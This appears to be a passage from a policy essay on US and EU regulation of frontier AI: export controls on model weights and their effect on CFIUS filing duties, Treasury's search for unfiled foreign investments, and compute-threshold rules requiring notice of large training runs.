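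### Model weights on the Commerce list

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It added the weights of larger closed models to the Commerce list under entry 4E091 and would require a licence to send them to any country.

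Those weights were critical technology under the CFIUS definition because they were on the Commerce list and controlled for regional stability, one of the reasons that count. This gave CFIUS jurisdiction over foreign minority stakes in the weights' developers if the stake came with a board seat, a board observer or access to technical information, unless CFIUS already had jurisdiction because the developer held sensitive personal data. The listing also made compulsory filing possible for any foreign investor, since the licence requirement was worldwide.

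The result would have surprised investors from allied countries. The law-firm alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* described a new licence exception, AIA, that allowed exports of the weights to companies headquartered in allied and partner countries. AIA is not one of the three exceptions that CFIUS recognises. A Japanese company could therefore have received a developer's weights without a licence, yet had to file before buying 3 percent of the developer with a board observer. The regulation's fifth example has the same structure. A British company, however, might have been exempt from filing even if it bought the whole developer, as an investor from an excepted state.

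Treasury chose the three exceptions in 2020, before AIA existed. When Commerce writes a new exception, CFIUS has to amend its own regulation to recognise it, so only the control-list half of the borrowed test updates automatically.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. In May 2026, Congress's audit office, GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, which remained legally in effect. GAO also found that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

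GAO was not considering CFIUS, but its reasoning matters for compulsory filing. The CFIUS test depends on whether an export would require a licence, not on whether anyone would punish an exporter who went without one. On that reading, foreign investors in a developer with listed weights had a filing duty from May 15, 2025. The opposing argument is that Commerce was treating the rule as though it no longer existed, so in practice no one would have applied for a licence, and a filing duty based on the rule would serve no purpose. The first argument is closer to the text. After GAO's decision, Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule and to weigh the risk, given that the government has five years to bring a case. The advice did not cover investors, though the same caution would have made sense for them.

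### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI developer Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that certain exports need a licence. The letter covered any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safety guardrails and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

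Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. On June 26, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted his statement that exports of the models no longer needed a licence. According to DW, Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks.

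Whether the letter made the models critical technology depends on which of its two legal grounds one considers. One was the emerging technology provision of the Export Control Reform Act, section 1758 (codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4817), which the CFIUS definition of critical technology cites. If Commerce validly controlled the models under that provision, they were critical technology even though the letter put nothing on a public list. Every foreign investor would then have met the licence half of the test, because the licence requirement covered every foreign person.

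The other ground was section 744.22(b), a Commerce regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, even if the item is on no control list. Such a requirement depends on who might receive the item and does not make the item a critical technology. If the letter had relied on this ground alone, it would not have created a duty for foreign investors to file.

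The answer rests on the emerging technology ground, which is open to challenge. The Act allows Commerce to impose interim controls by letter, but only on technologies identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. Mayer Brown does not mention such a process for these models. The firm also doubted that a model is "technology" in the legal sense, which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Commerce did not specify that item in its letter. If a model is not technology, the emerging technology provision does not cover it, and the duty to file with CFIUS fails too.

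Mayer Brown's other main objection was that the letter treated giving customers access over the internet as an export, although Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. This objection matters much less for CFIUS. Its test is applied as if the technology itself were being sent to the investor, so it does not depend on whether remote access is an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A ruling on that point would have affected CFIUS only if it reached the emerging technology ground.

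Treasury's explanation of the test creates a further doubt, because the proposed rule of May 2020 described the relevant Commerce licences as those for items on the Commerce Control List. The regulation itself refers simply to a licence from Commerce under its export rules, which a letter can require as well as a list can. The regulation's wording should prevail over an explanation of it, so the letter probably did make foreign investment in Anthropic subject to compulsory filing, apart from the usual exemptions and passive stakes.

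The letter affected the duty to file for 18 days. An investor who signed a binding agreement on June 15 probably had to file because of the letter, while one who signed on June 11 or July 1 did not. Parties must file at least 30 days before completion, so a deal signed during those 18 days could hardly have closed before the controls ended. The investor could then have argued that exports to it no longer needed a licence, since the regulation does not say which date counts for that question. But the models' status as critical technology was fixed on the day of signing.

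The letter may also have added less than it seemed to. Entry 4E091 was still on the Commerce list in June 2026. If Anthropic had trained the two closed models with at least 10^26 operations, which is likely for leading models of that year, their weights were already critical technology. If so, Lutnick's statement that exports no longer needed a licence accurately described the letter and Commerce's practice, but the unenforced rule still required a licence to export the weights. A foreign investor reading the Secretary's announcement would have had little reason to suspect that this requirement remained.

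A letter to one company is also a poor basis for requiring anyone else to file. Investors can look up a public list, but they may not learn of a letter unless the company tells them. Anthropic announced its letter the same day because it had to explain why its models had stopped working. A developer that received a narrower letter might have no such reason to disclose it, and its investors would have to ask about it during the deal.

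### After the November 2026 rule

Commerce finally removed model weights from its export control list in a rule on advanced chips and remote access to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reported that the rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed entry 4E091 and the AIA exception. For foreign investors who sign a deal with a developer now, its model weights do not trigger a filing duty. They may still have to file because of something else the developer makes, such as chip designs, or because a foreign government has a large enough stake in the investor.

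BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it. Treasury chairs CFIUS, so the department that depends on the list also helped to rewrite it. The announcement was about chips and data centres and did not mention foreign investment. The weights were removed from the list as part of the repeal of a wider export policy, which also ended a category of compulsory CFIUS filings.

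The same Commerce rule changed which investors in chip companies must file. It replaced the worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips with narrower ones that cover countries including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil. A Singaporean company that agrees to buy a US designer of those chips will generally have to file, but the chips alone will not require a French buyer to do so. The rule had these effects without CFIUS amending its regulations.

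Commerce could return AI models to its export control list. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could define the capabilities that worry the government and place models that have them in 0Y521, a holding category for items that do not yet have their own entry. Commerce controls items in that category for regional stability, so a model placed there would be a critical technology again, and its developer's next foreign investor might have to file.

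## How Treasury looks for deals that were never filed

Most foreign investment in the United States does not have to be filed with CFIUS, and parties who do have to file may not comply, so CFIUS has to find unfiled deals itself. It had the legal power to do so for decades but made little organised effort until recently. In section 1710 of FIRRMA, Congress told CFIUS to set up a process for identifying non-notified transactions, meaning deals within its jurisdiction that the parties did not file.

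The section leaves CFIUS to design the process. A separate provision of FIRRMA let Treasury centralise the work, which the member agencies had mostly done on their own. Congress also required CFIUS to report each year on the methods it used to find unfiled deals, how it could improve them and what resources that would take, how many deals it identified, and how many it flagged for further review.

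Congress has since required a similar search for American investment in sensitive technologies abroad. The law, codified in the U.S. Code's *Notification on investments*, makes notification compulsory and tells the Secretary to set up a process for finding activity that nobody notified. That search mainly checks compliance with the duty to notify, whereas the CFIUS search also has to cover the much larger group of deals whose parties were free not to file.

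### The team

According to Cooley's *CFIUS Non-Notified Transaction Enforcement* (2025), Treasury formalised the search as a central function in March 2020. The fullest public description of the team is Winston & Strawn's *Nowhere to Hide* (2021). Tyler McGaughey, who wrote it, was Treasury's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Investment Security from 2019 to 2021 and helped build the team. Before then, he writes, parties who chose not to file rarely heard anything more about it.

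In 2021 the team was part of the monitoring and enforcement unit in Treasury's Office of Investment Security. A deputy director and some of the unit's case officers worked only on finding unfiled deals, while their colleagues policed the agreements that parties had made with CFIUS. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2021 Annual Report*, a law-firm commentary, put the number of staff hired for unfiled deals since FIRRMA in the dozens. The hiring sections of the Committee's own reports give no figure for the team, so the scale of the government's search is hard to judge. In 2025 Treasury also set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists, to support its reviews. The Committee said its agencies had "considerable staffing shortages" that year.

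### From a lead to a request

In McGaughey's account, leads reached the team in three ways. Case officers searched press releases, bankruptcy filings and commercial databases every business day for deals ranging from public mergers to early investments in start-ups. Other agencies sent referrals, with the Justice, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense departments the most active. Members of the public sent tips to a dedicated e-mail address. CFIUS's reports also list media coverage and notifications from Congress. Its reports for 2023 onwards include classified reporting and disclosures by the parties themselves, which were not on the 2020 list.

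Each source misses different deals. A database records transactions that somebody announced or registered, so a quiet purchase of shares in a private company may never appear there. A tip requires a person who notices something odd and knows that CFIUS exists.

A case officer who finds a promising lead usually writes a short memo for a supervisor. If the supervisor agrees, Treasury's lawyers make a preliminary assessment of whether CFIUS has jurisdiction, and the case officer makes one of the security risk. The officer also checks whether some other law could deal with the problem, because CFIUS may act only where other laws fall short. All of this happens without the parties' knowledge.

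If the deal still looks worrying, Treasury asks the other Committee agencies whether they object to contacting the parties. The first e-mail is brief, usually does not mention CFIUS, and asks for a phone call about a confidential and time-sensitive matter. During McGaughey's time at Treasury, the team sometimes sent it within 48 hours of a deal making the news, to show companies that somebody was watching.

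The official inquiry then begins. The team asks for documents, a Treasury lawyer writes a formal analysis of jurisdiction, and the Committee decides whether to request a filing. Many inquiries end before that decision because the answers show that CFIUS has no jurisdiction or that the deal poses no real risk. Of the 50 inquiries that Cooley's lawyers handled between 2020 and 2024, 96 percent involved one to three rounds of questions.

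A request to file is hard to refuse. In its report for 2020, CFIUS explained that if the parties decline, any member agency may start a review anyway. Linklaters' *CFIUS's 2020 Annual Report to Congress* describes the requests as carrying an implicit, and sometimes explicit, threat to do so. Most parties file, and the review is the ordinary one except that the buyer already owns the business.

### What CFIUS can demand

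The Defense Production Act, which contains CFIUS's main powers, also lets it subpoena answers to its questions. Until late 2024, CFIUS's regulations let it compel the parties to an unfiled deal to provide only the information it needed to decide whether the deal fell within its jurisdiction.

The November 2024 rule that raised the maximum penalty also widened these powers. Ted Posner, a lawyer at Baker Botts, explains that since December 26, 2024, parties must also answer questions about whether the deal may raise national security considerations and whether filing was mandatory. CFIUS still cannot carry out a full review unless the parties file or it opens a review itself, but it can learn much about the risk before deciding whether to request a filing.

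The rule may have changed practice less than it appears to. Cooley reports that CFIUS was already asking about things like a company's government customers, and that parties often answered even when they thought the questions exceeded its authority. The rule gave CFIUS a legal right to answers it was often getting anyway. The new authority to ask whether a filing was mandatory is probably the more useful addition, because CFIUS previously had no clear power to demand the facts that would prove a missed filing.

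### No time limit

CFIUS can open an inquiry into an unfiled deal however long ago it closed. Posner points out that the transaction only has to have met the definition when it took place, so an investor can still face a review after selling its stake or otherwise losing control of the company. The security risk may outlast the investment if the investor learned technical secrets or had sensitive data sent abroad while it was in charge.

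The lack of a time limit on reviews affects whether parties file. In the model from the first section, a deal with a one-in-five chance of an objection costs $2.5 million on average to file. Leaving it unfiled costs $8 million multiplied by *d*, the chance that CFIUS reviews it, so filing is cheaper once *d* passes about 31 percent. Suppose that CFIUS has a one-in-ten chance each year of noticing the deal and reviewing it. The chance of a review by the end of year *n* is then 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 27 percent after three years and 34 percent after four. These parties would do better not to file if the law barred reviews after three years, but with no limit, even a one-in-ten chance each year is enough to make filing cheaper.

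The calculation slightly overstates the effect of the open-ended rule, because a loss ten years away matters less than a loss today and an old deal is probably harder to notice than a new one. Still, 39 percent of the inquiries in Cooley's sample arrived more than two and a half years after closing, and only 24 percent arrived within six months. Some of that delay may reflect a new team working through a backlog, in which case it should shrink.

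### The yearly figures

CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 describes how the Committee narrowed thousands of potential unfiled deals to 90 that it investigated, and made 62 official inquiries and nine requests to file. The table compares these numbers with those from earlier years. The figures for 2021 come from Linklaters' *CFIUS’s 2021 Annual Report to Congress*, those for 2022 from a summary on JD Supra, and the others from the Committee's own reports. A dash marks a number that these sources do not give.

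| Year | Potential deals considered | Investigated | Put to the Committee, or inquiry opened | Filings requested | Filed after contact, before any request | Requests as a share of the fourth column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | 117 | 17 | – | 14.5% |
| 2021 | – | – | 135 | 8 | – | 5.9% |
| 2022 | – | – | 84 | 11 | – | 13.1% |
| 2023 | Thousands | – | 60 | 13 | 3 | 21.7% |
| 2024 | Thousands | 98 | 76 | 12 | 5 | 15.8% |
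| 2025 | Thousands | 90 | 62 | 9 | 2 | 14.5% |

Treasury opened an inquiry into 78 percent of the deals it investigated in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. Case officers rule out most deals earlier, before an investigation begins. The Committee considered "thousands" of deals in 2025, which must mean at least 2,000, so it investigated at most 4.5 percent of them and requested a filing for fewer than one in 200.

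The fourth column counts different things in different years. For 2020 it counts the deals staff put forward to the Committee, and from 2023 it counts the inquiries Treasury opened. Cooley treats the two as equivalent when it adds the first four years together as 396 inquiries. They are probably close, but a small change between 2022 and 2023 may come only from the difference in what is counted.

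The rates also mix deals from different years. In 2022 the Committee requested eight filings for deals it had identified earlier, in addition to the 11 in the table. If all eight deals were from the 2021 group, that year's rate would rise from 5.9 to 11.9 percent, and 2021 would look much less unusual. The six-year average is more reliable than any single year's rate. Including those eight, it is 78 requests from 534 deals, or about one in seven.

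Broad screening began before the team existed. GAO found that one agency was already looking at thousands of deals in 2016, so the "thousands" of recent years don't necessarily mean that the government now screens more widely. Follow-up did increase at the start. Treasury officials said that requests for filings doubled in 2020, according to The Diplomat (2021).

### What the figures cannot show

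None of these rates measures *d*, the chance that CFIUS finds a risky deal that nobody filed. Nine requests in 2025 would be an excellent result if there were ten such deals that year, but a poor one if there were 100, and no public source reports how many there were.

A change in the rates is just as hard to interpret. Requests fell from 13 to 12 to nine between 2023 and 2025. The team may have scared more parties into filing, cleared its backlog of old deals, or become worse at spotting new ones. If few inquiries lead to requests, that could mean Treasury questions too many harmless companies, or that it sensibly checks doubtful cases before dropping them.

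Treasury could estimate how many risky deals its officers miss by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the deals they screened out. If officers rejected 3,000 deals and Treasury examined 300 of them without finding a problem, a statistical rule of thumb is that the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by the sample size, or 1 percent. As many as 30 risky deals might therefore remain among the 3,000, more than three times the number of filings that CFIUS requested in 2025. A sample large enough to be reassuring would take up much of the team's time, and it would not cover deals that never appeared in any database or tip. The reports for 2023 to 2025 do not mention such a check.

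### MineOne

In 2022 MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, bought land in Wyoming within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, where the United States keeps part of its nuclear missile force. It mined cryptocurrency there, which takes many specialised computers running day and night. Nobody filed the purchase with CFIUS, which learned of it from a public tip.

CFIUS concluded that no conditions on the company could resolve the risk. The government was concerned about both the location and the equipment, some of it foreign-made, which might have helped someone spy on the base. On May 13, 2024, President Biden prohibited the purchase and ordered the owners to sell within 120 days. CFIUS mentioned the case in its report for 2024, without naming the company, as an example of how complex unfiled deals tend to be.

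Compulsory filing would not have caught MineOne, because land purchases never require a filing. Two other parts of the 2018 reform mattered more: jurisdiction over real estate near military bases, which closed the gap Tarbert complained of in his testimony, and an office ready to act on a tip. The case is weaker evidence for Treasury's own monitoring, since the lead came from outside. The order also took nearly two years, and a forced sale could not undo any spying that had already happened.

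### Suirui and Jupiter Systems

Suirui, a Chinese video-conferencing group, bought the US company Jupiter Systems in 2020 without a CFIUS review. Jupiter makes large display systems for control rooms. In July 2025, President Trump prohibited the acquisition and gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter, because the government feared that Suirui could tamper with products used by the armed forces and in critical infrastructure.

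A review, an investigation and a presidential decision normally take 105 days in total. Even if the parties withdrew and refiled more than once, most of the five years had probably passed before any review began. The law-firm alert *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* treats the case as a reason to get clearance before closing. A buyer might well agree after spending five years building up a business and then having to sell it by a deadline. During those years, a company the government considered dangerous owned a supplier to the military.

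Unfiled deals are a small part of the Committee's work. In 2024 and 2025, CFIUS handled 672 filings, while its contacts with the parties to unfiled deals led to 28 requests or early filings, equal to about 4 percent of that total. But at least two of the President's four prohibitions in those years concerned deals that the parties had not filed before closing.

The comparison exaggerates how much more dangerous unfiled deals are, because CFIUS asks for a filing only after it has found a reason to worry. The remedies also differ. When CFIUS objects to a pending deal, the parties can quietly abandon it, as seven did in 2025, and no order is necessary. An owner that has already closed cannot undo the deal so easily, and an order may be the only way to make it sell.

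### Does the search make people file?

McGaughey advises parties with a sensitive deal to file, saying the Committee will find them anyway. Jupiter's owner, however, went five years without an order. Officials want companies to believe that unfiled deals will be found, and lawyers who handle filings and inquiries gain from that belief, so the lawyers' confidence deserves some skepticism.

The filing numbers are modest evidence at best that the new team scared parties into filing. Linklaters counted 262 distinct transactions before CFIUS in 2020 and 340 in 2021, while requests to file unfiled deals fell from 17 to eight. Both changes fit that explanation, but 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, when companies did fewer deals, and the short-form declaration became available to everyone that year. By 2025 the number of distinct deals had fallen to about 274, although the search had continued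 throughout. Changes in the amount of foreign investment could explain most of this movement.

Treasury's search can even discourage filing at one stage. Lawyers at A&O Shearman, writing on Mondaq, suggest that after a first contact from Treasury it may sometimes be better to wait for a formal request than to file at once. Waiting can make sense because only about one inquiry in seven leads to a request, and a buyer that has already closed can no longer avoid a forced sale by filing early. By volunteering, it gains some goodwill and, if the Committee clears the deal, safe harbour. Only ten filings in three years came from parties who had heard from Treasury but had not yet received a request. If the search does encourage voluntary filing, it must do so mostly before closing, when the parties can still change or abandon the deal.

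### The cost to harmless investors

Companies that receive an inquiry complain about its cost and length, and above all that it never officially ends. Cooley's 50 cases are the best public evidence on these inquiries. They make up more than a tenth of all inquiries in the period, and CFIUS publishes nothing comparable. But they come from one firm's clients, mostly technology and life-science start-ups and their investors, and the firm has an interest in a gentler process.

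Only three of the 50 led to a formal filing. Seven involved investments of less than $1 million, and two were worth about $200,000 or less, so legal fees could be a large part of the deal's total cost. In at least 58 percent of the cases, the US business was not a TID business, the only kind subject to compulsory filing. A few inquiries concerned investors who turned out to be American. In five cases, CFIUS asked more questions over six months after receiving its previous answers, and in one it did so a full year later.

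CFIUS does not send a closing letter when it stops pursuing a deal, so a start-up that answered every question and heard nothing more cannot tell its next investor that the matter is over. If the deal is within CFIUS's jurisdiction, the parties can file a declaration and hope for clearance. Otherwise they are legally safe but have no document to prove it, because CFIUS gives safe harbour only to deals it has the power to review.

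The usual reply is that few companies face an inquiry. Treasury opened 62 in 2025 after considering thousands of deals, and Cooley's 50 cases were about 2 percent of the more than 2,000 matters its team advised on. A&O Shearman's lawyers describe the process as triage, in which Treasury screens many deals but focuses on few. Squire Patton Boggs infers from the thousands of deals screened that many do not warrant a filing, though it warns that the investor often bears all the risk after closing.

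The reply is strongest when the alternative is a universal duty to file. If answering an inquiry and preparing a declaration each cost $50,000, inquiries at the 2025 rate would cost companies about $3.1 million a year. A duty to file 3,000 deals a year would cost them $150 million, and officials would have to read all the filings. The $50,000 figure is invented, but the ratio depends mostly on the number of companies involved. The early screening takes place entirely inside the government and costs companies nothing.

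The total cost to companies may be small, but a business that raised $500,000 and spent $50,000 on lawyers has still lost a tenth of that money answering a question about an investor's nationality. Treasury could reduce that burden without searching less by asking each question only once and setting itself a deadline for replying. Closing letters, which Cooley says companies want most, would be harder to provide. A letter that bound CFIUS would give a company safe harbour without a full review, and the Committee might regret it if new intelligence arrived. A letter stating only that CFIUS had no further questions for now would be easier to give, though it might not reassure a nervous investor much.

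## Notifying the government of a large training run

CFIUS can search for unfiled deals partly because a deal usually leaves a public trace, such as a press release or a database entry. A training run happens inside a data centre, and its developer may announce nothing until the model is ready. Governments that want to know earlier have therefore tried to require someone to report it. Such a rule has to specify which event triggers a report, who files it, which authority receives it, and what it contains. Two American schemes and one European one differ on these points, although all three began with a compute threshold.

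### The event that triggers the duty

Suppose a developer decides on February 1 to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Training starts on March 1 and uses 10^24 operations a day. The total reaches 10^25 on March 10 and 10^26 on June 8, and the run ends on June 28.

Security is the best reason for wanting early notice, because a developer needs time to secure a data centre. If developers must report a planned run, the government can learn of it a month before it starts. If they must report when training passes 10^26 operations, the government has 20 days before the run ends. If they must report only on completion, the weights already exist, and anyone who wanted to steal them may have had weeks to prepare.

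An early trigger is harder to enforce, however. The computers' logs show when a run started, but a plan may exist only in a few people's heads and may change every week, so an agency would struggle to prove that a developer had failed to report a plan. It would also receive notices of runs that never happened.

### What 10^26 operations takes

A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. In a large run it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so suppose it averages 40 percent of its peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. One chip would then need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to perform 10^26 operations. A developer who wants to finish in a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs about 29,000 chips.

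The table applies the same assumptions to every threshold in the three schemes, with an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Threshold | Chips needed for 100 days | Rental cost | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 | $139,000 | US order of 2023, for models trained mainly on biological data; outbound rules, for notification |
| 10^24 | 290 | $1.4 million | Outbound rules, for a ban where the data are mainly biological |
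| 10^25 | 2,900 | $14 million | EU AI Act; outbound rules, for a ban |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $139 million | US order of 2023; Commerce proposal of 2024 |

Chips several times faster are already in use, and a run using them would need proportionally fewer chips. The cost excludes salaries, data and the failed experiments before a successful run, so it understates what a developer spends. Still, a university department could afford a run of 10^23 operations, while only a large company or a well-funded start-up could afford one of 10^26.

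### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences.

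Developers had to report continuously on "ongoing or planned" training and how they protected it, on who owned and held the weights and how they secured them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The duty was therefore broader than notice of an upcoming run, and closer to a standing questionnaire.

The order required companies to report planned training, but its interim threshold covered a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the threshold did not cover a training run that was only planned. That reading conflicts with the order's purpose, and a careful company would have reported anyway, but a successor rule should cover training that "will use" more than the threshold amount.

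Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they trained anything. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that means 100,000 chips. The 29,000 chips in the example reach only 2.9 × 10^19, so their owner would not have had to report owning them, even though they can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. A cluster at the threshold could complete the same run in 29 days.

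This mattered more for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreigners' large training runs. The interim test required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A foreign company that rented 29,000 chips for 100 days would have met the first condition but not the second.

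Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President survey industry for national defence purposes. Critics objected that Congress had meant this power for questions about factories and supplies, and that a permanent reporting regime for software needed a new law. A company that wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is too small to deter one spending $139 million on a training run. Individuals face up to a year in prison, which could deter them.

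### The Commerce proposal and the end of the order

Commerce's export control bureau, BIS, surveyed some developers in early 2024 and in September proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the lower one for biological data. Companies would have had to tell BIS every quarter about any run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about security, model weights and test results, which they would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

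The reports would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The developer in the example decided on February 1 to start on March 1, so it would have had nothing to report in January and would have reported the run on April 15, 45 days after it began. Had it decided in December, BIS would have known by January 15. Because each report looked six months ahead, if a company planned a run more than three months in advance, BIS would have learned of it before it started. Companies probably plan most runs of this size that far ahead, since they have to secure tens of thousands of chips first.

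President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, when the reporting duty had lasted about a year, and BIS never finalised the proposal. The Defense Production Act protects confidential survey answers from publication, so outsiders can't tell how complete the reports were or whether officials acted on them.

Congress wrote mandatory CFIUS filing into a statute, so the duty to file remained when Treasury replaced its trigger. Biden put both the duty to report large training runs and its trigger in an executive order, so his successor could revoke them together.

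### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a stricter deadline. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities serious enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that the model will.

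Under the second alternative, a developer's plans can trigger the duty to notify. The Act's preamble explains that developers have to allocate computing power in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission told developers to estimate the total before the main run starts. The developer in the example would have to notify by February 15, two weeks before starting. If the notification period began only when the model crossed the threshold, the deadline would be March 24.

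The notice need only contain the information that shows the model meets the condition, which is much less than Commerce wanted. Its legal effect is larger, though, because the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission also publishes a list of such models. The developer may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The developer does not have to wait for an answer before training.

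The duty to notify has applied since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model that nobody reported. It is unclear whether the duty covers a model that the developer hasn't decided to offer in Europe. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a company that trains one purely for internal use has some ground for not notifying.

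### The outbound rules: investors who report

The US Treasury runs a third scheme, the Outbound Investment Security Program, which screens American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. Its *Outbound Investment Security Rule* places the duty to notify on the investors, whom it calls "U.S. persons". American law can't easily compel a developer in Shenzhen to report its training runs, but it can require a California venture fund to report its investment in that developer.

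The rules took effect on January 2, 2025. According to Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, an American may not make a covered investment in a company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological. Some military and surveillance uses lead to a ban however much computation was used in training. Below those levels, section 850.217 of the regulations requires notification if training used more than 10^23 operations, or if the system has certain sensitive uses, such as controlling robots. Other AI investments are outside the programme.

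The investor notifies Treasury within 30 days after completing the deal and decides for itself which group the deal belongs to. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal approval process. Treasury therefore learns of the training run only indirectly, through the investment, and the run may have finished a year earlier.

The scheme does cover some planned activity. In explaining its 2024 rule, the US Treasury wrote that a company counts as engaging in a covered activity if it is raising American money specifically to do so, even though the regulation uses the present tense. A company also can't avoid the rule by pausing the activity while it raises funds. Commenters wanted an exemption for trivial amounts of covered activity, but Treasury refused, partly because a small start-up can grow quickly with an experienced investor's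 help.

Reporting is difficult for investors because another company trains the model. They must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and Treasury acknowledged that the company itself may be their only source. An investor can ask for a written assurance that a model used less than 10^23 operations but has no practical way of checking it. A developer reporting its own training run can check the figure against its logs.

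According to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the department received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, covering semiconductors as well as AI. It also monitors investments that nobody notified. In July 2026 it fined a US company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). By contrast, CFIUS has announced no fine for a missed compulsory filing in eight years.

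### Treasury gives up its thresholds

On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed removing the compute thresholds to carry out the COINS Act, a 2025 law that gave the outbound programme a statutory basis. The proposal would bar Americans from making covered investments in companies in China or the other listed countries that develop any AI system. The category of AI investments that require only notification would therefore disappear.

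Treasury reasoned that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). Less than two years earlier, by contrast, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance when it put model weights on its export control list, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

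Treasury's change of mind is evidence against compute thresholds, but weaker evidence than it appears. Congress had not asked for the change, and National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out that the statute lets Treasury set technical parameters for both notification and bans. Treasury is deciding which investments to forbid, so a threshold that misses one dangerous company lets American money reach it. It could abandon the distinction because it was willing to lose nearly all private American investment in Chinese AI. A domestic notification duty without a threshold would cover every firm that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model, and officials would learn little from the filings.

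The proposal isn't final. Comments were due by December 7, 2026, and the law-firm alert *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rules Add Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) gives March 13, 2027 as the statutory deadline for final rules, with the existing thresholds in force until then. The proposal would let parties to a live deal ask Treasury for non-binding feedback on whether the rules forbid it. A similar service would suit a training-run duty well, because developers could use it when they can't tell whether a run counts.

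### Training after the main run

Compute thresholds work best when a developer trains a model once, but developers now do much of the work after the main training run. That run, called pre-training, teaches a model to predict text and other data. The developer may then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior led to success.

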